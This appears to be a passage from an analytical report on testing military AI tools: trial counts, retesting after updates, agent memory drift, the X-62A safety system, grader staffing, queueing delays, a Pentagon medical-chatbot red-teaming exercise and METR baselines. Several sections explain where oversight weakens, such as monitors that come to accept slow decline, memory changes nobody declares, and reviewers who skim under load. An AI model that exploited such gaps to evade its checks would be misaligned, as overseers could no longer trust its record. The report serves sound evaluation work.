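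This saving is possible because people no longer label a random sample, so Dorner and colleagues' limit doesn't apply. But the programme has to assume that the software catches unknown failures as often as known ones. If the software can't recognise a move that uncovers an attack, it will approve every such move, and the 415 trials will show nothing about them.

People could check the approved proposals for such failures, but showing that they make up less than 1% would mean reading another 299 proposals without finding one, which would take the full 150 hours the programme was trying to avoid.

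## How much must be tested again when a system is updated?

Testers ran the 299 clean trials behind the 1% claim on one version of the reallocation tool. After an update, the headquarters needs a reason to believe that the old results still apply. The usual assumption, which Richard and colleagues call "evidence currency", is that a test result remains a good guide to the fielded system until someone declares a change, which triggers new tests.

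A programme could retest everything after each change. Testing one 1% claim takes 150 grader hours, and testing it separately for ten kinds of operation takes 1,500. Testers also need officers who haven't seen the scenarios. Few test teams could keep this up if new models reach users within 30 days of release, as the Pentagon wants. At the other extreme, a programme could trust the old results, which takes no testing and does no harm unless the update has made the tool worse.

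The Department of Defense's February 2025 guidebook gives reasons to doubt both approaches. It describes comprehensive testing as no longer feasible for many AI components, and it lists rapid configuration changes among the factors that make it hard to generalise from particular tests.

### What can change

| What changes | Example for the reallocation tool | Where the effects could appear |
|---|---|---|
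| Base model | The supplier replaces the language model | Any proposal |
| Prompts | Developers ask for shorter explanations | Any proposal, and how officers respond to it |
| Tools | The agent gains access to a second logistics database | Proposals that use the database, and later steps that build on them |
| Data | A fuel feed switches from gallons to litres | Proposals that depend on fuel |
| Operating conditions | The headquarters goes from exercises to war | Situations that were rare or absent in the old tests |
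| Stored memory | The agent keeps notes on which proposals officers refused | Unknown until testers compare its behaviour |

Developers normally record the first three kinds of change, so testers can find out about them. Data and operating conditions can change without the developers doing anything, but people at the headquarters may notice.

Changes in memory are the easiest to miss. An agent with a memory saves notes as it works and later adds some of them to the text that its language model reads, so the model's input changes even though the software stays the same. Suppose officers refuse three proposals to move an engineer company because a bridge is down, and the agent notes that the engineers should stay where they are. A month after the bridge reopens, the agent may still leave them out of its plans. Configuration records would show no change, so nobody would order a retest.

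Richard and colleagues give the example of an agent that maintains a picture of activity at sea from one watch to the next. It passes on its inferences along with real observations, and the officer taking over can't tell them apart. Wiping its memory at each change of watch would restore the version testers examined, but would also remove the continuity the agent is there to provide.

Deleting a bad note from an agent's memory may not be enough, because the agent may already have used it in a summary or shared it with another agent. Testers can check whether memory is causing a change in behaviour by altering the stored notes, keeping everything else the same, and comparing the results with those of a copy that has no memory. To trace the change to a particular note, they need a record of where each note came from, which developers rarely keep.

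### Retesting what a change could affect

Change-impact analysis means working out which parts of a system a change could affect and retesting only those. Suppose 36 of the 299 original cases depend on the fuel feed that switched to litres. Developers correct the conversion, and testers rerun those 36 cases and keep the other results. Grading then takes 18 hours instead of 150.

This works when engineers can trace how data move through the software. They can't trace a language model this way, because training can adjust parameters that contribute to many different answers. A model update meant to improve summaries could also change how the tool weighs a late fuel report. After a change of base model, the earlier results for all 299 cases may no longer hold, unless the programme has other evidence that an answer is unaffected.

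A programme can at least decide in advance how to treat each kind of change. Richard and colleagues suggest screening rules to determine which evidence remains valid, and change-control plans that pre-approve a limited range of modifications. They cite American guidance on medical devices as a model for these plans. A plan for the reallocation tool might allow corrected unit names after a short check, but require new trials for a new data source and a full retest for a new base model.

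Developers can also limit the damage that a change could do by putting a fixed safety system around the part that changes.

### 100,000 lines of changes in 21 flights

The best-known example is the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School flies. In December 2022, engineers began loading AI software into it for Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency (DARPA, *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight*, 2023). ACE trained AI agents to fly dogfights, which are close-range fights between aircraft.

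Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports that engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 flights, an average of almost 4,800 lines per flight. The flights took place between December 2022 and September 2023 (Defense One, 2024). The Test Pilot School's commandant told Aerospace America that engineers often made changes overnight and uploaded them while the aircraft was taxiing or already in the air.

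Several organisations shared the checking. Johns Hopkins APL, a university laboratory, coordinated the contributors' changes for every ACE flight test from late 2022. It also built the software that connected the agents to the aircraft, including training rules and safety protocols. Companies tested their own agents. Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World* describes testing in simulation, then with real aircraft hardware, and then in supervised flight. The company expected an agent to win more than 90% of its offensive fights and lose fewer than 10% of its defensive ones. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a similar sequence for ACE teams in general.

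The X-62A could also act as its own ground simulator, which let engineers try new software on the aircraft before take-off, according to Breaking Defense's *Inside the special F-16 the Air Force is using to test out AI* (2023). None of these accounts lists the checks for each flight, so it is unclear how much of the three-stage process was repeated after an overnight change.

The overnight changes were acceptable because the aircraft had a safety system that the team did not change. According to The Air Current, an aviation news service, the system monitors more than 200 limits and dates from the late 1990s. When the aircraft approaches a limit, the system disconnects the experimental software, stabilises the aircraft and hands control to a safety pilot. After engineers upgraded the aircraft's computers in 2022, early flights tested whether the F-16's own flight controls still worked as expected.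 An official quoted by AFRL, the Air Force's research laboratory, said the safety system's design allowed updated agents to fly again within hours.

The safety pilots provided a second layer of protection. A specially trained F-16 instructor sat in the rear seat and could switch off the AI at any time. Shield AI's rules included stopping a fight if an aircraft dropped below 10,000 feet or came within 1,000 feet of another, so a pilot might have had to intervene even when the aircraft was flying normally. Kohler reports that the pilots never had to use the safety switch during the dogfights.

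The team could therefore assess safety and fighting skill separately. The safety system stayed the same between flights, so earlier evidence about it remained useful even though evidence about how well an agent fought could go out of date overnight. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, called the agents "completely unproven robots" but rated every flight test as low risk, meaning no riskier than normal F-16 flying.

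The 21 flights are weak evidence about the agents themselves. Even if the software had never changed and no flight had needed a takeover, they would show only that pilots need to take over in fewer than about 13% of flights. Flying also revealed problems that simulation had missed. For example, test pilots found that Shield AI's agent closed in too aggressively before firing, and engineers corrected this in the agent's training.

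The fast pace also depended on a small number of qualified people. The aircraft could fly twice a day, but only three people were qualified to sit in the rear seat in January 2023, according to Breaking Defense.

The aircraft is still used for this kind of work. In The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (2026), Lockheed Martin says its engineers tested updates in hours and sent them to the aircraft in the field. The Aviationist's *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (2026) reports 27 autonomous intercepts over eight flights. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes tests of a newer safety layer that blends a pilot's commands with those of a backup controller. The layer completed all 14 test points, including some in which the pilot deliberately pushed against the limits. A human gave the commands in those tests, so they don't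 show how the layer would handle an AI agent.

A headquarters tool is harder to protect this way, because a bad plan doesn't cross a measurable limit such as a minimum altitude. The rule that blocks unannounced moves of screening units is a partial equivalent. Testers would need to recheck this rule when someone changes it or when an update gives the tool a way around it, such as permission to message units directly. A plan could follow the rule and still be bad, so testers would also need new evidence about the tool's proposals after an update.

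### Comparing the two versions case by case

Paired regression tests, which run the old and new versions on the same cases, can supply much of that evidence. If testers keep the old proposals and the graders' verdicts, people need to judge only the cases where the new version proposes something materially different. For the reallocation tool, software could flag any change in the unit, its destination or the timing.

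Suppose testers have 1,000 stored cases, and the new version makes the same proposal as the old one in 900 of them. Graders then spend 50 hours on the other 100 instead of 500 hours on all 1,000.

| | Cases | Old version's failures | New version's failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same proposal | 900 | 12 | 12 |
| Different proposal | 100 | 8 | 14 |
| Total | 1,000 | 20 | 26 |

In the 100 changed cases, the update fixed four failures, caused ten new ones and left four cases failing. If the update were equally likely to fix a case or break one, a split at least as uneven as ten to four would happen about 18% of the time. Testers therefore can't be confident that the new version is worse overall, but they have ten specific failures to show the developers.

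The same shortcut works for the 1% claim. If the new version repeats the old proposal in 270 of the 299 clean cases, graders need to judge only the other 29. The claim holds if all 29 new proposals are acceptable and the cases still represent the tool's work. But if graders passed a bad proposal the first time and the new version repeats it, the test will miss it again.

Grading only the changed proposals may save much less time when the update is a new base model. If the new model changes 700 of the 1,000 proposals, graders need 350 hours. Some of those changes may be due to chance, which testers can measure by running the old version twice. If those two runs differ in 6% of cases, chance may explain much of a 10% difference between versions. Graders still have to judge all the changed proposals, but testers shouldn't attribute every new failure to the update.

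Pairing is harder for agents, because they choose what information to look up. Richard and colleagues describe software that records every response an agent receives, so that testers can replay them later. But if the new version requests something that the old one never requested, the recording contains no response to replay.

Stored cases also become less useful as developers learn from them. A developer who corrects the ten new failures one by one can get a perfect score without improving the tool on other cases. Testers can reduce this problem by keeping some cases secret and replacing a share of them at each update.

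None of this retests the officers. Tool B made 100 wrong proposals in 1,000, and its officers caught 70% of them. Suppose an update cuts the wrong proposals to 80, but its more confident explanations lead officers to catch only half of them. Then 40 wrong proposals get through instead of 30. A paired test of the algorithm would show an improvement even though the human-machine team had become worse. An update that changes how the tool presents its advice therefore needs at least a small trial with people.

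### Counting old trials at a discount

If testers think old trials are still partly relevant, they can count each one as a fraction of a new trial. With 400 old trials at half weight and 100 new ones, the total is:

equivalent trials = new trials + weight × old trials = 100 + 0.5 × 400 = 300

If none of the 500 trials failed, this is just enough to support the 1% claim. Bayesian statisticians call this kind of discount a power prior. Any old failures get the same weight as old successes, so testers can't count only the successes.

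The result depends heavily on the weight:

| Weight of each old trial | Equivalent trials | Failure rate below, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 3.0% |
| 0.25 | 200 | 1.5% |
| 0.5 | 300 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 500 | 0.6% |

The 95% confidence holds only if the weight is right. If the update raised the tool's failure rate to 2%, the tool would still have a 13% chance of passing all 100 new trials, compared with a 0.2% chance of passing all 299 trials in a full retest.

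Discounting earlier trials can save a lot of work when updates are frequent. If each update halves the weight of all earlier trials, a programme that starts with 299 clean trials needs about 150 new ones each time to maintain the 1% claim. If earlier trials keep 80% of their weight at each update, it needs only 60, which gives a manager under time pressure a reason to argue for a higher weight.

The best justification for the weight given to old test results would come from the tool's own history. A programme could fully retest the tool after several prompt changes and measure how much the failure rate moved. If it hardly moved, a high weight would be reasonable after similar changes, but this would be little evidence about a new base model. Testers should set the weight before they see the new results.

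Judging the changed proposals directly is safer than guessing how much weight to give the old trials. The share of unchanged proposals is the wrong weight to use. If 90% of proposals stayed the same but half of the rest were wrong, the new version would fail at least 5% of the time.

### Evidence from use

Some evidence can come only from use, because no exercise reproduces a year of stored memory or a real enemy's behaviour. Richard and colleagues conclude that the decision to field an agent becomes "a continuing act", which officials must revisit as evidence arrives. The Pentagon's guidebook also moves away from separate test events towards a "campaign of learning" throughout a system's life, with continuous validation of fielded systems that learn or are often updated.

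Evidence from service has the advantage of coming from actual users and the real mix of easy and hard cases. A headquarters that receives 1,000 proposals a day also produces far more cases than an exercise could.

But people may be harmed before anyone detects a problem, and someone still has to judge the outputs. Suppose an update doubles the tool's failure rate from 1% to 2%. Graders read 1,000 random proposals and raise the alarm if they find 16 or more failures. They would have about an 85% chance of detecting the increase. If the rate hadn't changed, they would have about a 5% chance of raising a false alarm. Ten graders would need about 12 days to read the 1,000 proposals. In that time the tool would make about 12,000 proposals, with roughly 120 more failures than at the old rate.

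Fielding an update in stages reduces the harm. Suppose the tool's 1,000 daily proposals are spread evenly across ten similar headquarters, and only one receives the update at first. The tool makes 700 proposals a week there, slightly more than the ten graders can read, so detection still takes about 12 days, but extra failures fall from about 120 to about 12. A much smaller first stage would slow detection, because graders would run out of proposals to read. The first headquarters also needs to resemble the others, since graders would learn little from a quiet one about how the update performs in a busy one.

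Monitoring software can check every run for unusual behaviour, such as a sudden change in which databases an agent queries. Richard and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Shukla in which monitors with adjustable thresholds detected problems faster than those with fixed ones. But they warn that if a monitor keeps updating its baseline for normal behaviour, it can end up classifying a slow decline as normal. Methods for monitoring changes in data are also more mature than those for monitoring changes in what agents do.

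One remedy is to keep a frozen copy of the agent that officials approved, including its original memory, and regularly run a paired test that compares it with the fielded agent on a sample of live inputs. If the two disagree on 5% of 300 inputs a week, graders have 15 pairs to judge, which takes 15 hours at one hour per pair. They can't assume the frozen copy is right, because the fielded agent may have learned something useful.

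Regular checks also help a programme decide when its evidence should expire. Suppose a tool has a 10% chance each month of an important change that nobody declares. The old results would have an 81% chance of still describing the tool after two months, but only a 53% chance after six. A programme that wants at least an 80% chance would have to retest every two months. Evidence could also expire after an event, such as a new mission or an unusually high rate of disagreement with the frozen copy.

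Richard and colleagues call how much change should trigger a retest or a withdrawal a primary unresolved question. Many of the methods they review come from preprints, and researchers have not validated them under command-and-control conditions.

Richard and colleagues also recommend assigning the remaining uncertainty an owner as well as an expiry condition. The owner needs the authority to restrict the tool or switch it off. If the evidence on moves near the front expired during an operation, the owner could limit the tool to routine moves in the rear until graders had judged new cases. Without that option, a commander who depends on the tool would be under pressure to extend the old approval. An extension may sometimes be right, but the owner should have to sign it, give a reason and set a new date.

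## How many reviewers does a programme need?

The Department of Defense does not appear to have published a staffing ratio for AI testing, such as a number of graders per system. The law on its operational test office (DOT&E) doesn't set a ratio either, and requires only "sufficient professional staff". In 2007, according to DOT&E's *Manpower Study Results*, the office's director said he lacked such staff. The number of officers overseeing programmes had hardly changed since the office opened in 1983, while new laws and duties had nearly doubled the workload. He asked for 22 more posts, nine of them for overseeing operational and live-fire tests. The request lists the understaffed duties, but not how many programmes one person could handle.

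A ratio for AI would also need an agreed definition of an AI tester. GAO's fiscal year 2024 audit, *Artificial Intelligence*, found that the department had started to define and identify its AI workforce but had not finished.

The armed services have general methods for working out staff numbers. Under the U.S. Air Force's *Manpower and Organization Standard Work Processes and Procedures* (2024), analysts list the work a unit must do and measure how long each task takes. They add an allowance for meetings, administration and similar duties, and divide the total by the hours one person is available each month. The full process is complicated enough that the Air Force asked the research organisation RAND to look for ways to make it more efficient (Robbert, Harrington and colleagues, *Air Force Manpower Determinants*, 2020), but a programme can get a first estimate with much less effort.

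### Calculating the number of graders

The estimate divides the hours of grading by the hours that each grader can supply:

reviewers = (systems × versions a year × trials per version × graders per trial × hours per judgement) / (productive hours per person × target utilisation)

Productive hours are the hours left in a working year after leave, illness, training and other duties. Target utilisation is the share of those hours that the programme plans to fill, with the rest kept free for repeated tests and disputed verdicts.

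The inputs in this example are illustrative. A department has 40 AI systems and receives 12 versions of each a year. It runs 300 trials per version, about the number needed to support a 1% claim. Two graders each spend 15 minutes judging every trial. A grader has 1,500 productive hours a year, and the department plans to use 80% of them.

40 × 12 × 300 × 2 × 0.25 = 72,000 hours

72,000 / (1,500 × 0.80) = 60 people

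Changing one or two inputs can change the answer enormously:

| Scenario | Grading hours a year | Graders needed |
|---|---|---|
| Base case | 72,000 | 60 |
| One grader per trial | 36,000 | 30 |
| Two hours per judgement, for long agent runs | 576,000 | 480 |
| Claim of a failure rate below 0.1% (2,995 trials) | 718,800 | 599 |
| One full test a year, and eleven tests a tenth of the size | 12,600 | 11 |
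| The 0.1% claim, with the same reduced retests | 125,790 | 105 |

The stronger claim requires about ten times as many people, and 599 graders would be about 6% of the Pentagon's test workforce. Smaller retests cut the base case's work by more than four-fifths, but only if the programme has good reason to think most of the old results still apply.

Small errors also compound, because the formula multiplies its inputs. If each of the five inputs in the numerator is 20% higher than the department assumed, the department needs about 150 graders instead of 60.

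The time per judgement is probably the easiest of the five to measure. The Air Force manual recommends timing qualified people who work at an average pace, and several of them if possible. It warns against using records that staff fill in themselves, because people tend to account for an eight-hour day instead of recording how long each task takes. It also asks for at least six months of workload data, which a new AI programme won't have, so the programme would have to start with a pilot and correct the estimate later.

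The number of productive hours is less certain. *Civil Service Employees*, an undated Army training text reposted online, gives a figure of 1,736 productive hours a year for each civilian, which would reduce the base case to 52 graders. But the Department of Defense requires its testers to complete 80 hours of further training every two years, and people who grade AI may need more.

Graders may need a lighter workload to review well. Each of the 60 graders makes 4,800 judgements a year. If the tools fail 1% of the time, a grader sees about one failure a week, and people tend to miss things that appear so rarely. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum load for each reviewer and checking it against measures such as how many planted errors they catch. If the department limited each grader to four hours of grading a day on 200 days a year, it would need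 90 people, who would still have time for other work such as writing new test cases.

### Planning for the busiest month

Forty tools from different suppliers would probably need testing at different times. If all forty run on the same base model, each new release of that model changes every tool at once and creates 6,000 hours of grading. A grader with 1,500 productive hours a year has 125 a month, so finishing within a month takes 48 graders, even if they do nothing else.

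Less frequent releases reduce the total work but not the number of people needed at the busiest times. If the supplier releases a new model four times a year instead of twelve, the annual total falls from 72,000 hours to 24,000. Sixteen people could do that much work if it were spread evenly over the year, but finishing the work for each release within a month would still take 48.

| Graders | Time to test all 40 tools | Share of the year spent grading |
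|---|---|---|
| 16 | 3 months | 100% |
| 24 | 2 months | 67% |
| 48 | 1 month | 33% |
| 96 | Half a month | 17% |

With 16 graders, the department would finish testing each model just as the next one came out. If delivery, integration and security approval take half of the Pentagon's 30-day target for new models, the department would need 96 graders to finish testing in the remaining 15 days.

The Air Force's staffing rules instead set staff numbers by average workload, normally over 12 months, because staffing for the peak inflates costs. This would give the department 16 graders, or 20 if it aimed for 80% utilisation. Managers are supposed to handle peaks by moving work to quieter periods, changing procedures, paying overtime or hiring temporary staff.

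Moving work is the most promising of these options. Sixteen graders have 2,000 hours in the first month, enough to test 13 of the 40 tools. The department could start with the tools that could do the most harm and keep the other 27 on the old model, if the supplier still offers it. Overtime helps less. Even if everyone worked 50% longer, testing would take two months, and tired graders would probably miss more.

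Temporary staff would need training and security clearances before the release, so the department would have to recruit them in advance. Borrowing graders from other programmes works only if those programmes use a different base model, because programmes that share a base model will be short of people in the same month.

The department could also test some shared behaviour once instead of forty times. If 100 of each tool's 300 trials covered behaviour common to all the tools, running those 100 only once would cut the total from 12,000 to 8,100, and 33 people could finish in a month. Testers would first have to show that each tool's own prompts and data don't alter that behaviour. CNAS's *Safe and Effective* (2025) similarly recommends that the Pentagon give testers and contractors common, validated simulation tools so that they don't each build their own.

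Using several suppliers would spread the load too. If ten tools ran on each of four base models, and each model had three releases a year in different months, 12 graders could test every release within a month. But suppliers don't schedule their releases around military testers, and two could easily release new models in the same week.

If the department pays for 48 graders, they will need other work for about eight months of the year. The Air Force's rules count standby time only when it is essential to the mission and no other work can be done during it. Graders could spend the quiet months preparing new cases and planted errors, which would also improve the next round of testing.

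### Why waiting times rise so sharply

Work would arrive unevenly even without a large release. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a standard formula from queueing theory to study tasks that arrive at random and wait for scarce human attention:

average wait = *u* / (1 − *u*) × (1 + *v*) / 2 × average time per task

Here *u* is the share of time the reviewer is busy. The variability of task times, *v*, is their variance divided by the square of their average. It is 0 if every task takes the same time, and higher if a few tasks take much longer than the rest.

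If an official takes a week on average to review a test plan, is busy half the time, and *v* is 1, a plan waits one week before its review begins. The table shows how the wait changes as the workload grows, for one official and for five who can each review any plan.

| Share of time busy | Average wait with one official | Average wait with five officials |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 week | 0.05 weeks |
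| 80% | 4 weeks | 0.6 weeks |
| 90% | 9 weeks | 1.5 weeks |
| 95% | 19 weeks | 3.5 weeks |

The wait grows so fast because an official catches up only in spare time, the 1 − *u* in the formula. An official who is normally busy 80% of the time and falls a week behind needs five weeks to recover. One who is normally busy 95% of the time needs 20 weeks, and another busy spell may come before then.

Plans wait less time with five officials because each plan can go to whoever is free first, but this works only if the officials can do each other's jobs. If five specialists each cover one field, each has a separate queue, and when they are busy 80% of the time, their plans wait four weeks instead of about three working days. Training the specialists to cover for each other would shorten the waits, but a plan might get a weaker review from someone outside its field.

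A large pool of graders hardly has this problem. In the base case, the department could do the work with 51 graders who were busy 95% of the time. If judgements arrived one by one at random, each would wait only about four minutes. Spare time matters much more for a small group of specialists, or when hundreds of trials arrive together.

Even a few minutes' delay can be too long when officers are handling alerts from a tool in use. Suppose an agent asks for human approval six times an hour, and each request takes eight minutes to settle. One officer would be busy 80% of the time, and requests would wait an average of 32 minutes. With a second officer, the average wait would fall to about a minute and a half.

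*SARC* (2026) points out that the rule for when an agent must ask a person also determines how many people the system needs. If requests wait until the action can no longer be reversed, human oversight comes too late. For example, if a unit can turn back only in the first 15 minutes and requests to a single officer wait longer than that, one officer is not enough. Instead of adding staff, a programme can send fewer requests to people, block that kind of action altogether, or refuse any request that nobody has answered in time.

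Software that helps the reviewers may not shorten the queue. In an invented example, an official takes ten hours to evaluate each test and is busy 80% of the time. The average wait is 20 hours. Software then starts drafting the evaluations, and the official spends four hours checking each one. In one out of ten, the official misses an error that takes another 40 hours to fix. The average work per test falls from ten hours to eight, but the average wait rises from 20 hours to 23 because each long repair delays every test waiting behind it.

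If the same official had been busy 90% of the time, the software would have cut the average wait from 45 hours to 33. Bartolucci and Vivo likewise find that a nearly overloaded team gains more than a less busy one from the same reduction in average time. Their results come from a mathematical model, not from a test with real reviewers.

They also find that busy reviewers have a reason to check less. Each hour spent on one output delays all the others, so it makes sense to let more low-risk and medium-risk outputs through unread. Patent examiners seem to respond in this way. According to *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), when promotion leaves examiners with less time for each application, they search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less likely to be valid.

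A shortage of graders might therefore never cause a delay. If the department hired 30 graders instead of 60 and kept its deadlines, they could still make all 288,000 judgements by spending seven and a half minutes on each. The department would complete the same number of tests, and probably only a check with planted errors would reveal the shortage.

### The people and places that the formula leaves out

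The formula covers only graders. A full test of the human-machine team also needs the other people and places listed in the next table. The table shows a hypothetical department's resources for one year. Each full test takes 20 officers for five days.

| Resource | Available in a year | Needed for one full test | Full tests possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 graders | 72,000 hours | 150 hours | 480 |
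| Test participants | 2,000 officer-days | 100 officer-days | 20 |
| Two red teams | 80 team-weeks | 2 team-weeks | 40 |
| Four data analysts | 800 days | 8 days | 100 |
| One range or simulator | 40 weeks | 1 week | 40 |
| Two oversight officials | 80 weeks | 1 week | 80 |

This department can run 20 full tests a year, because it runs out of participants before it runs out of anything else. Hiring another 60 graders would not raise that number. Doubling the number of participants would allow 40 tests, but the department would then also need more red teams and more time on the range.

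The 20 full tests take only 3,000 grading hours, or about three people's work. The other graders could test the remaining 460 versions only as algorithms, without their users. Bartolucci and Vivo similarly define an office's capacity as the time of its scarcest reviewers, often senior staff or specialists, instead of its total number of employees.

DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Resources* describes several shortages. The office wants more trained operational testers and more cyber red teams to play the attacker. It says cyber test teams need more expertise in cloud systems and in attacks and defences that use AI. It also says measuring the performance and risk of AI-enabled systems takes people who can integrate software and analyse large amounts of data. After the recent cuts, the office plans to study which skills the department's testers lack.

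More staff would not fix every shortage, because some tests lack threat models or aircraft. Recent programmes for electronic warfare on ships had only two threat models that the intelligence agencies had validated for operational tests. The Army has no fighter aircraft to play the enemy in air-defence tests, so it depends on the other services for them.

Secrecy can cause a similar delay. DOT&E listed classified networks and workstations in secure rooms among its needs in fiscal year 2023. If graders can read a tool's outputs only at ten desks in such a room, 48 graders on a single shift can do only ten people's work. The 6,000 hours of grading after a model release would take almost five months instead of one.

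Participants may also have to be in a particular place. Michael Boardman, who wrote the Seoul session report with Helmer and colleagues, expects testing to be repeated whenever a system's use or surroundings change, possibly at short notice and in the theatre of operations. A pool of trained officers at home would be little help to a headquarters abroad that needed a new test that week.

The developer's engineers could fill some of these gaps and may already have the right clearances, but the independence rules limit their role. They can answer questions and fix faults, but they should not decide whether their own product passes.

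### The Pentagon's test of medical chatbots

The largest published test of military language models by people was a red-teaming exercise by the Pentagon's AI office and the non-profit Humane Intelligence. According to DefenseScoop's *CDAO exposes ‘biases that could impact the military’s healthcare system’* (2025), more than 200 clinicians and healthcare analysts tested three well-known models on summarising clinical notes and giving medical advice, and reported over 800 possible vulnerabilities and biases. Nextgov's *DOD announces completion of pilot to identify medical AI vulnerabilities* (2025) gives the same figures, but both outlets rely on the Pentagon's announcement.

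The exercise shows that the military can find hundreds of qualified people for a test. It may have been easier to arrange than a test with a headquarters staff, because the participants were volunteers who worked with fictional patients. But the exercise covered three models in two roles, or six combinations. If each person worked on only one, each combination had about 33 participants, close to the "tens" that Helmer and colleagues consider realistic for most systems.

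The 800 findings can't show how often the models fail. DefenseScoop doesn't report how many conversations the participants had or how long they spent on them, and red-teamers look for failures on purpose. The findings were only potential problems. Checking them would take another 400 hours at half an hour each, not counting second opinions.

Besides listing faults, the Pentagon planned to use the exercise to build standard sets of test questions for evaluating future suppliers and tools. In the formula, this would mean one large effort, then fewer human-judged trials for each later version. The AI office was also writing a guide so that other parts of the department could run their own exercises. If each of the 40 systems in the base case needed its own exercise with 33 participants, that would take about 1,300 people.

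### METR's shortage of human baselines

METR's estimates for AI models depend on how long each task takes a skilled person, so people have to do the tasks first. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) describes these people as knowing the field but not the particular task.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) increased the number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. But METR had measured human times for only five of the 31, compared with six of the 14 before, and the rest are estimates. If those estimates are too long, the models that complete the tasks will look more capable than they are. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* still lists this set of tasks as current.

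Timing one person on each of the other 26 tasks would take at least 208 hours, and much longer if some tasks take several days. That minimum is only about seven weeks' work for one person at 30 hours a week, so the total hours may not be the main obstacle. One person is unlikely to have the skills for every task, and a reliable average needs several people per task.

A headquarters would also need human baselines if it wanted to know whether the reallocation tool plans better than its own staff. If officers took four hours to plan each of 300 cases by hand, they would need 1,200 hours, as much as one grader supplies in a year in the base case. The headquarters could reuse those plans to test later versions of the tool, as long as the cases still resembled its work. But if the next tool planned whole campaigns and each case took an officer a 30-hour week, 300 baselines would take 9,000 hours.
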